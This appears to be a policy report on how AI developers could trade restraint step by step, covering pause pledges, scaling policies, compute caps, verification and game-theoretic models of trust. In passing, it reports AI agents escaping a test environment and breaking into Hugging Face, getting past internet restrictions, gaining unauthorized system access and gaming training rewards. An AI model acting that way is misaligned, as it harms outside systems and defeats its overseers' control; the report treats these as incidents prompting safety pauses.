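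His main example is a model that could guide a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer could deploy it only where determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and would have to make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A developer that could not do both should neither deploy the model nor store it.

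Karnofsky thought that people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on such a pledge. Those who expected the capability soon would expect safeguards soon, while those who thought it was a long way off would expect to do little more than run tests. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had said they intended to.

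The trigger is hard to observe. In a decisive test, novices would try to build a real weapon with the model's help. Developers instead mostly ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is an easier task. A poor score suggests the model is still far from the threshold, though it can mislead if the model would do better with different prompts or tools. A good score does not show that the model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests show the capability is near.

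These pledges still leave the first mover at risk, because the developer whose model first crosses the threshold has to hold back while its rivals carry on. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, for example, a model with "Critical" capabilities needs safeguards even during development, but the framework cannot oblige OpenAI's rivals to wait. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), preliminary evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might meet that threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

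### Pausing together

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that would make the rivals wait too. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and withholds related research.
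3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with an auditor's help.
5. Developers resume only after reaching a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

A developer that finds a danger therefore does not have to stop alone. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organize a joint pause: public pressure, a contract among the developers, separate contracts with a shared auditor, and law. They like public pressure least because nobody can enforce a pause that depends on it. A contract among the developers is more binding, but a developer could break it and pay the penalty. They see a shared auditor as close to the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept, and they think the law should eventually require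 such pauses.

The scheme does not specify what counts as failing a test or which models are similar enough to require a pause. This matters because a company might declare a false alarm to protect its lead or to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent tests and whistleblower protection as safeguards.

Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. European Union law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the American Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. An agreement among rivals to stop developing products could violate both, and American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could make their pledges independently, without discussing them, and let an auditor or regulator pass on news of a failed test. They also advise against retaliating against companies that stay out. They raise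 the possibility of a limited exemption, but say they are not specialists in this law.

These precautions would weaken the scheme. Companies that cannot discuss their plans cannot negotiate a quorum or a start date, and may end up with separate pledges under which each waits for another to pause first. A shared auditor avoids this problem if each company promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure.

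The scheme also has to include the right companies. Alaga and Schuett thought a pause was unlikely to let Chinese companies catch up, partly because those companies had less reason to build frontier language models. Several Chinese companies have since built competitive models, so a pause among American companies alone would now leave out more serious rivals.

### Conditions that work in reverse

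A pledge can also weaken if rivals misbehave. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary pledges include an escape clause that applies when a developer without such a pledge is close to building a more capable model. The clause limits what a company can lose by pledging, so the company needs less trust in its rivals to make the pledge. But rivals also learn from the clause that the restraint may end as soon as they get close.

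OpenAI's framework has a clause of this kind for cases where another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" such a release, it "could adjust" the level of safeguards it requires in that capability area. It must first judge that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

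OpenAI's clause on rival releases applies only if a rival has released a similar model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) left out the safeguards condition when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own caution can reduce it. But every other developer can reason the same way. Suppose two companies have safeguards worth 8 on some scale, and a third releases a similar model with safeguards worth 3. Both careful companies could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. Each might judge that its own change added little risk, even if the two changes together added a lot. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising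 the framework, so this clause may change.

Anthropic had made a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready in time.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, makes the company's promise to delay highly capable models depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic will also delay if it cannot yet match the safeguards of competitors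 with such models and has strong evidence that all of them can make that argument.

If competitors are close behind and at least one lacks strong safeguards, neither promise applies. Unlike OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's does not provide for lowering existing safeguards in that case, but Anthropic has not promised to wait. If every leading company adopted the same terms, and none was clearly ahead or yet able to argue that the risk was contained, each company's position could excuse the others, and all of them could carry on without breaking a promise.

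In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that such a scenario has not yet happened.

People who valued the old pledge because it constrained the company have reason to object. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company most, which is when competitors are close. A rival also cannot check whether Anthropic still believes it has a significant lead. In Anthropic's defence, the company could always rewrite its policy, so the old pledge was never as binding as it looked. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward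 large commercial opportunities, and that the law would have to be stricter than the companies' own rules.

Later revisions kept the competitor terms but narrowed the gap between them. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances, and in the July text it said that it "would strongly consider" doing so. If the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already pose similar risks, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision. These rules give more people a chance to object but leave the decision inside the company.

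### Voluntary pledges with sanctions

None of these company policies includes an outside penalty for a breach. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what penalties could add. In the model, two teams race for a large prize. In the main example, a careful team gives up 1 unit of payoff each round and moves at speed 1, while a careless team gives up nothing and moves at speed 1.5. But carelessness may lead to a disaster that wipes out the careless team's gains.

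In this example, if the risk of disaster is below about 33 percent, the teams earn more in total when both are careless. Above about 78 percent, carefulness spreads on its own. In between, the teams would do better if both were careful, but carelessness spreads.

Before the race, the two teams can agree to be careful, and the agreement binds only if both accept it. If a team breaks it, its partner or an outside institution punishes that team by slowing it down. A team that refuses the agreement can be careless without penalty. But teams that sign and punish cheats are also careless when their opponent refuses, so refusing does not bring an easy win.

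Han and colleagues found that openly careless teams dominated when the risk was low. Teams that signed and punished cheats dominated in the lower part of the middle range, and at higher risks most teams were careful without signing. Penalizing all carelessness, whether or not a team had signed, worked less well. When punishing slowed the punisher little and the careless team a lot, it suppressed carelessness even at low risk, where the teams gained from it. When punishing slowed both teams equally, it left much more carelessness in the middle range than voluntary agreements did, although some teams signed those agreements and cheated.

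The low-risk result depends on the assumption that a disaster ruins only the careless team, so the total leaves out any harm to its competitor and everyone else. If an AI disaster also harmed the public, a 30 percent risk could hardly be acceptable. The model also describes a short race between two teams drawn from a population of 100 that copy successful strategies, whereas the leading AI companies are few and can plan ahead.

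The sanctions are also strong. Teams detect every breach, and in the main example the penalty cuts a cheating team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. An AI company has no obvious way to slow a rival that much, but a supplier of computing power might be able to. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud providers could write pauses into their terms of service and restrict access to their machines during a pause.

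## Whether AI restraint can be divided into small, reversible steps

Rivals who want to exchange restraint step by step need a unit of restraint to exchange. A government with a hundred bombers can scrap ten and ask its rival to do the same. AI developers have no equally obvious unit. They can hold back at many points between planning a model and selling it, and a company that holds back at one point may go ahead as usual at all the others.

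A real step is as safe to try as the steps in the base example only if the side taking it can reverse it quickly and a rival that cheats in the meantime gains little lasting advantage.

### Seven candidate steps

The least demanding step is to share incident reports and safety research, which slows nobody down but can change what a rival does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure of the escape prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

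A developer that delays a release loses sales, but it can still use the finished model, including to help build the next one. OpenAI delayed its model Astra in August, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this was the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cyberattack risks. A developer can also release a model but limit its dangerous features to selected users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a plan to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber skills first, and to include more people working on defence later. Such limits make misuse harder without slowing development.

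Pausing a class of training, such as runs in which a model can reach the internet, slows development, though perhaps only in one area. A cap on the computing power used in each training run applies to every area and is easy to divide into steps, because the parties can raise or lower a single number. They can check compliance only if they know where the chips are, so declaring chips and data centres is useful before anyone accepts a limit. Halting frontier training, the training of models at or beyond the current limit of capability, comes closest to full restraint and may be too large to risk as a single step.

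| Step | What it costs | How a rival could check it | How quickly the side can withdraw it | What a cheater gains meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports and safety research | Embarrassment, legal exposure, some know-how | By reading them, though omissions stay hidden | At once for new reports, never for old ones | The other side's lessons |
| Delay a release | Sales and customers | Easily for public releases, poorly for private use | Within a day if the model is ready | Customers, and a model it can use in secret |
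| Limit dangerous features | Some sales, and trouble for legitimate users | By testing the public version, but not private access | Within hours | Sales to users whom others turn away |
| Pause a class of training | Research time, idle staff and chips | Only with access to the company's records or machines | Within days | Better models and methods, which it keeps |
| Cap compute per training run | Capabilities that need larger runs | By locating chips and inspecting their use | At once on paper, months to finish a larger run | A model stronger than any permitted one |
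| Declare chips and data centres | Commercial and military secrets | Against sales records, power use and satellite images | At once for updates, never for sites already declared | A hidden reserve of computing power |
| Halt frontier training | Future revenue and any lead over outsiders | By inspecting all large data centres | Within days if staff and chips stay in place | Possibly a decisive lead |

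Once a government has declared its data centres to a rival, it cannot take the information back, and a hostile rival may use the declaration as a list of targets. Two governments could limit this danger by declaring a few sites at a time, each waiting for a similar batch from the other before revealing more.

### What stopped in 2026

The leading developers took several of these steps in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. The smallest step affected a single model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access to that model, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

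The Hugging Face attack led to a much wider stop. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to execute code "fairly quickly" and reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

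OpenAI then continued smaller runs under stricter controls but kept its largest planned RL run on hold. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, but it expected to release Astra soon.

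Some of the burden continued after the pause. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Anthropic paused less of its work. It paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber evaluations of them, and had resumed both by 31 August. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier RL environments it used to train unreleased models. Most RL had resumed by the same date, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring software.

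On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented OpenAI and Anthropic as diverging, because Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic's pause in risky training probably overlapped with that dispute. Neither company offered its pause as a concession for the other to match, and both used the time to repair their own safeguards. The episode shows that developers can stop parts of their work, but it is poor evidence that one developer's restraint will lead another to respond.

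OpenAI's next pause was broader and shorter. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further by attacking it.

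That pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which seems to count from the day it stopped the single run. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after disclosing other incidents on 25 September. If the wider pause began that day, it lasted about six days.

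Anthropic took a larger step in the autumn, when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei announced the change on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over a rival.

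Anthropic's existing models stayed on the market. The company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026), and continued smaller internal research, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it resembles a voluntary first move more than the summer pauses do.

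### A pause can end overnight

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had paused in response and relied on public statements could have held back alone for three weeks without knowing it.

Developers can resume training quickly after a pause because they still have their chips, staff and saved models. This makes a pause fairly safe to try, since a company that catches its rival cheating can be training again within days. But the rival keeps what it learned by cheating.

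Suppose two equally advanced companies agree to pause for three months, and one secretly keeps training. If the other finds out when the pause ends, it can restart immediately, but it will be three months behind. If both then move at the same speed, the gap never closes. If the cheater's new model speeds up its research by 10 percent, the gap grows to 4.2 months over the following year. The honest company may narrow the gap by copying the cheater's methods, but only if it can find out what they are.

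An agreement could require a cheater to delete the model it had trained, but the cheater would keep what it had learned from the training. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. It restarted from an earlier saved version, but used what it had learned to change the training environments and stop the model from learning the same tricks again. A cheater's rival would also have to trust that no copy of the deleted model remained.

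Even a short pause in AI training carries some of the danger of a permanent breach. A side can limit its pause to a few weeks, but a rival that keeps training during those weeks may benefit from what it learns long after the pause ends.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, have proposed a much more demanding form of restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing AI systems.

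The draft's main limits concern the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model:

- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition must approve and monitor the training.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition forbids it.

The ban would cover training runs of a size that developers had already completed by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, four and five times the limit. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous.

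To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and put inspectors in data centres. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 H100s provide. These Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 for 16 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cheater with 1,600 hidden chips, worth about $50 million, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a week, so the training limit depends on how well the coalition can find chips.

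Better algorithms would weaken the limits too, because they let developers get more from the same amount of training. If they cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ within two years just to keep capabilities where they were. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research that advances AI toward superintelligence. Such research is harder than chips to count or divide into equal portions.

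Scher and colleagues present the full agreement as an end goal and include a plan for reaching it in stages. The parts also depend on each other, which suggests an order. Governments could declare their chips first, then admit inspectors, then accept a cap on training runs at the size of the largest so far and lower it in steps. Three tenfold cuts, for example, would lower a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP to 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely it is that chips will spread or AI will begin to improve itself rapidly, and some such developments would make reliable monitoring impossible.

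A partial pause could still be worth something, depending on which countries it covers. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused but could not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They would not regard either result as safe, but the extra time matters a lot to anyone who thinks safety researchers could make good use of two years.

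Capping the size of training runs would also slow progress, even without limits on research. Suppose developers use four times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms triple what they get from it, so that effective computing power grows twelvefold a year. If an agreement froze the size of training runs, effective computing power would only triple each year, and developers would need about 27 months to make the progress that used to take 12. They would still reach any given level eventually, so the delay is valuable only if someone uses the extra time.

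Declarations alone would not slow AI development, though they would make a later cap easier to check. The draft's critics could fairly object that governments would be giving up secrets in return for restraint that might never come. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even the full agreement would mean losing beneficial uses of AI and the American lead, and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

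### One developer left out

Even people who favour slowing down doubt that a halt can work unless everyone joins. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Axios reported that during OpenAI's August pause, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters he felt urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

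A pause in AI development cannot be built up by adding one company at a time, because the last to join may account for most of the benefit. If the leading developer pauses for six months and the next is two months behind, a new capability arrives only two months late. If four of five developers stop completely, the fifth determines when the capability arrives.

Restraint can also be divided by depth rather than by membership. All five developers could begin with a limit that slowed each of them by a tenth. The frontier would then move a tenth more slowly, and no company would gain on the others. If that worked, they could tighten the limit. Every developer would have to join from the start, but each would risk little, so this may be easier to agree on than a halt by a few. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between the choices a company can make alone and pacing across the whole field, which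 it thinks requires governments and industry to coordinate and verify.

One developer's restraint also helps more when the danger is an accident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test at OpenAI, and OpenAI could have prevented the attack whatever its rivals did. Suppose each of five developers has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a given month. If one of them stops its risky work, the chance of at least one accident falls from 9.6 to 7.8 percent. That reduction holds even if its rivals don't stop too, as long as they don't respond by taking more risks.

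### Progress stored up for later

A pause might also delay progress and then lead to a sudden jump when it ends. Engineers can keep improving algorithms while a large training run waits, and companies can keep buying chips. The next model may then be a bigger advance than it would have been without the pause, which leaves less time to adapt.

This objection matters more for longer pauses. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year. After a six-week delay, it would have about 8 percent more than at the original start date. That would shorten a 13-week training run by about a week, so the run would still finish about five weeks late. After a two-year halt, the company would have four times as much computing power, and its first training run could produce a sudden jump in capability. The objection is therefore weak against the pauses of 2026 and much stronger against the long halt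 in the MIRI draft.

Scher and colleagues' restrictions on research would reduce the store of new algorithms but not the number of chips. The parties could also end a long halt by raising the cap a little at a time and testing the new models before each increase. OpenAI did something like this on a small scale in August, when it used smaller runs to check its safeguards before restarting the largest one.

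Safety work also accumulates during a pause. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, the delay let Anthropic put more people on safety and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Staff doing this work are also not preparing a faster restart. A company that keeps its engineers on capability research throughout a pause delays its progress by much less than the length of the pause.

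### Easy steps and hard ones

Companies may most readily accept the steps that restrain them least. Incident reports and limits on features do not slow development. OpenAI's August pause left smaller runs and product work going, and its September pause ended within two weeks. A series of such steps could make both sides feel that they were cooperating while they kept racing at nearly full speed.

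These steps are weak evidence of a company's character, since an opportunistic company would also fix a security hole that embarrassed it. A rival should learn more from Anthropic's six-week delay than from many reports, because the company gave up time in a close race.

But small steps can prepare for larger ones without proving that whoever takes them is trustworthy. Declaring chips makes a later cap enforceable. OpenAI's report of its escaped agents led Anthropic to look for similar failures, and Anthropic paused some training after finding them. This didn't require either company to trust the other.

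Some easy steps can also be extended. In November Anthropic began to wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build its successor. UNN notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Two weeks restrains the company very little. It could offer to wait 30 days if its rivals adopted a wait of their own, and 60 if they matched that, provided each side could check that the other's new model was not already helping to build its successor.

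## What rivals can and cannot see of each other's AI progress

Rivals who exchange restraint step by step can see some of each other's progress fairly well and some of it hardly at all. A promise not to build a large data centre is much easier to check than a promise not to let a new model help build its successor. A large data centre is conspicuous and needs a great deal of electricity, whereas a model's work on its successor happens on the company's own computers.

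### Visible chips and hidden methods

The supply of chips is the easiest part to watch, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a secret supply chain for AI chips as very difficult to build.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and other equipment, a large data centre with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts. Outsiders can look for a site that size in power records and satellite images. The 1,600 hidden chips in the earlier example need only about 2.2 megawatts, and a cheater could put them in an ordinary industrial building.

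How a company uses its chips is harder to see, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Even after a company releases a model, outsiders may not know how much computing power went into it. Scher and colleagues chart the training of notable models using figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, but only some of those models have confident estimates because public data is lacking.

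Rivals can test a released model, but they learn only what its developer could do some months earlier. They cannot test models that a developer keeps for its own use.

Algorithms and training methods are the least visible part of AI progress. A better method may take up a few pages of code, and a rival that knows exactly how many chips a company has still doesn't know how much the company gets out of them. Suppose the rival knows only that better algorithms multiply each chip's effective computing power by between two and ten each year. Its estimate of the company's total effective computing power could be off by a factor of five after one year and 25 after two.

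Rivals also have trouble detecting AI systems that do research inside a company, because from outside, a chip running such a system looks the same as one running a system that answers customers' questions.

### What a clean record is worth

An initiator that cannot see every breach learns less from each step that appears to go well. Suppose it is 60 percent sure that its rival is trustworthy, and that every opportunist breaches at every step. Let h be the probability that a breach goes unseen. A trustworthy rival always has a clean record, while an opportunist has one only if the initiator misses every breach. After n clean steps, the belief that the rival is trustworthy is

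0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4hⁿ)

The initiator's belief reaches the threshold of 0.75 when hⁿ falls to 0.5, so one clean step is enough only if the initiator misses no more than half of all breaches. If it misses 90 percent, the first clean step raises its belief from 0.6 to just 0.625, and it needs seven clean steps to reach the threshold. If it misses 99 percent, it needs 69, which takes almost six years at one step a month.

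The initiator also takes losses while it learns, because an unseen breach still does harm. With h at 0.9 and each step a tenth the size of full restraint, it expects to lose about 0.21 over the seven steps. It then gains an average of only about 0.03 from one round of full restraint, so the test is worthwhile only if full restraint lasts for several rounds or if the steps are much smaller.

All this assumes that each step gives the initiator a fresh chance to catch a cheat. Suppose instead that there is a 90 percent chance that an opportunist does all its cheating where the initiator never looks. The first clean step again raises the belief to 0.625, but every clean step after that adds nothing. For example, an initiator that counts chips every month learns nothing more about secret work on algorithms by counting them for another year. The Soviet biological programme survived for years in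 such a blind spot.

A second method of checking helps if it catches breaches that the first one misses. If each method misses half of all breaches, independently of the other, the two together miss a quarter, and one step with no detected breach raises the belief to 0.86. If both miss the same half, the belief rises only to 0.75.

### When restraint looks like racing

An observer can also make the opposite mistake and read restraint as aggression. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) models a stag hunt in which the follower sometimes misreads the leader's restraint this way and responds with aggression. Applied to the base example, the paper's formula raises the leader's trust threshold from 0.75 to 0.75/(1 − π), where π is the chance of a misreading. If π is 10 percent, the threshold is 0.83. If π is 25 percent, the leader has to be certain that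 the follower is trustworthy, and above 25 percent no amount of trust is enough.

A first move of restraint can reduce trust if the other side misreads it. Suppose the follower is 90 percent sure that the leader is trustworthy and expects a trustworthy leader to hold back. The follower also knows that it misreads restraint as racing 10 percent of the time. If it then sees what looks like racing, its confidence that the leader is trustworthy falls to 47 percent.

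Acemoglu and Wolitzky then let the two sides take turns leading over many rounds. If both always know how the follower read the last move, each can excuse a reprisal that it knows came from a misreading, so two well-meaning sides eventually recognize each other and settle into cooperation. If only the follower knows how it read the move, the leader meets hostility it can't explain. When misreadings are rare enough, neither side thinks one is likely to have caused the other's hostility, so the two may get stuck in conflict permanently. In a third version, in which the sides remember only the most recent exchange, they fall into conflict and try cooperation again at regular intervals.

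Unlike governments, the players in these models care only about the current round. But the difference between public and private misreadings suggests that AI rivals could benefit, with little effort, from telling each other what they think they saw. For example, a company that pauses training while buying chips to serve its customers may look as if it is preparing a larger run. If its rival raises that suspicion, the company can explain the purchase.

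### First moves and noisy signals

Earlier in this report, a visible first move ruled out mutual racing between two trustworthy actors. But Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even a slight error in observing a first move can remove its effect.

The base example shows why. Suppose two actors know that both are trustworthy, but the follower misreads the leader's move 1 percent of the time, in either direction. If the follower is certain that the leader will race, it treats any restraint it sees as a misreading and races. The leader foresees this and races too. Mutual racing is therefore stable again, as it was when both chose at the same time. Mutual restraint is also stable, but the leader can no longer bring it about by going first.

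This problem does not arise in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, where racing never looks like restraint, so a follower that sees restraint can be sure it is real. AI rivals cannot be sure, because a company that trains in secret can look just like one that has paused.

Game theorists have offered several replies to Bagwell. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that he considered only outcomes in which neither player chooses at random. If players can randomize, his game always has another equilibrium, which is close to the outcome with perfect visibility when the noise is small. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that small noise also almost always leaves at least one backward-induction outcome nearly intact when there are several leaders and followers.

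Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, make a simpler and more convincing objection. Bagwell's follower ignores what it sees because it is already sure what the leader will do. Real observers are nearly always at least a little unsure, so they have a reason to look, and the leader has a reason to show them something.

Better verification can make up for a lack of trust. In the base example, the follower holds back if, after seeing apparent restraint, it is at least 75 percent sure that the restraint is real. If it misjudges whether the leader is holding back 1 percent of the time, it can reach that confidence even if it initially gave the leader only about a 3 percent chance of restraint. That initial estimate must be at least 25 percent if the follower is wrong 10 percent of the time, and 56 percent if it is wrong 30 percent of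 the time.

But a follower that is already sure what the leader has done won't make the effort to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that if the follower has to pay even a small amount to see the leader's move, the outcome is the same as if the move were invisible. Going first regains its value when the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of going first when the follower can buy a more or less precise signal. A government convinced that its rival is racing may still spend its whole intelligence budget looking for signs of racing rather than restraint.

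People in the laboratory did not behave as Bagwell's result implies. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had leaders choose between two options. They could commit to their own favourite outcome, worth 4.80 to them if the follower went along, or settle for the 3.20 they would get if both sides chose at once. There were three groups of 40 people. Followers saw the leader's choice perfectly in one group, with a 1 percent chance of error in another, and with a 10 percent chance in the third. Each person played five rounds with changing partners.

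With a 1 percent error rate in what followers saw, 13 of the 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the last. With a 10 percent error rate, the number rose from 7 to 14. The larger error discouraged leaders at first, but they learned that most followers believed what they saw. However, these players knew the exact error rate and opened an envelope after each round to find out what the leader had really done. Rivals in AI may wait years to find out what the other side really did, if they ever do.

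### Inspections that reveal too much

A state that wants to prove it is not arming can open its territory to inspectors. If they would catch any breach at once, its rivals no longer need to trust its intentions. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom do this.

Their answer is that inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also finds out how to attack the base. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

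The base example can illustrate both. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch a breach in time to cancel its benefit. An opportunist gets 1 by complying and 2 × (1 − d) by cheating, so it complies if d is at least 0.5. Suppose the inspecting side could gain 1.5 × d by exploiting what its inspectors learn, or 1 by keeping the agreement. It keeps the agreement only if d is at most about 0.67, so an inspection scheme works if d is between 0.5 and 0.67. If the secrets are worth twice as much, the upper limit falls to about 0.33 and no scheme works. A larger gain from cheating can have the same effect. If cheating would bring 5 instead of 2, d has to be at least 0.8, which is above the original upper limit.

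Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three different periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and war followed in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without permission. During the Cold War, the superpowers also mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

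In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extend the argument to 24 military technologies. For each, they ask whether an observer can tell military from civilian use, and whether the technology is mixed up with so many other activities that an inspection would expose them too. A nuclear plant can serve a power company or a weapons programme, but it stands apart from the rest of a country's military, so inspectors learn little else there. Warships are part of many military activities, but observers can easily tell a battleship from a freighter.

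With some technologies, such as cyber weapons, only close access to a system would show what it is for, and the same access could reveal the secrets of many other weapons and products. States have rarely agreed to limit such technologies. Vaynman and Volpe call this category the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it.

That forecast concerns military uses of AI, and limits on training may be somewhat easier to verify. Inspectors can recognize and count AI chips without reading any code. But the data centre they visit may also hold customers' files, military work and the weights of the company's best model. A government that learned a rival's training methods during an inspection could use them to advance its own AI. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent, because its inspections ended after a set period to limit what each side could learn. A single count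 of chips would similarly reveal less than permanent inspections.

Coe and Vaynman also assume enough access makes cheating visible. This assumption is reasonable for missiles but less so for algorithms, because an inspector could walk through every room of a laboratory without learning that a researcher had found a better way to train models.

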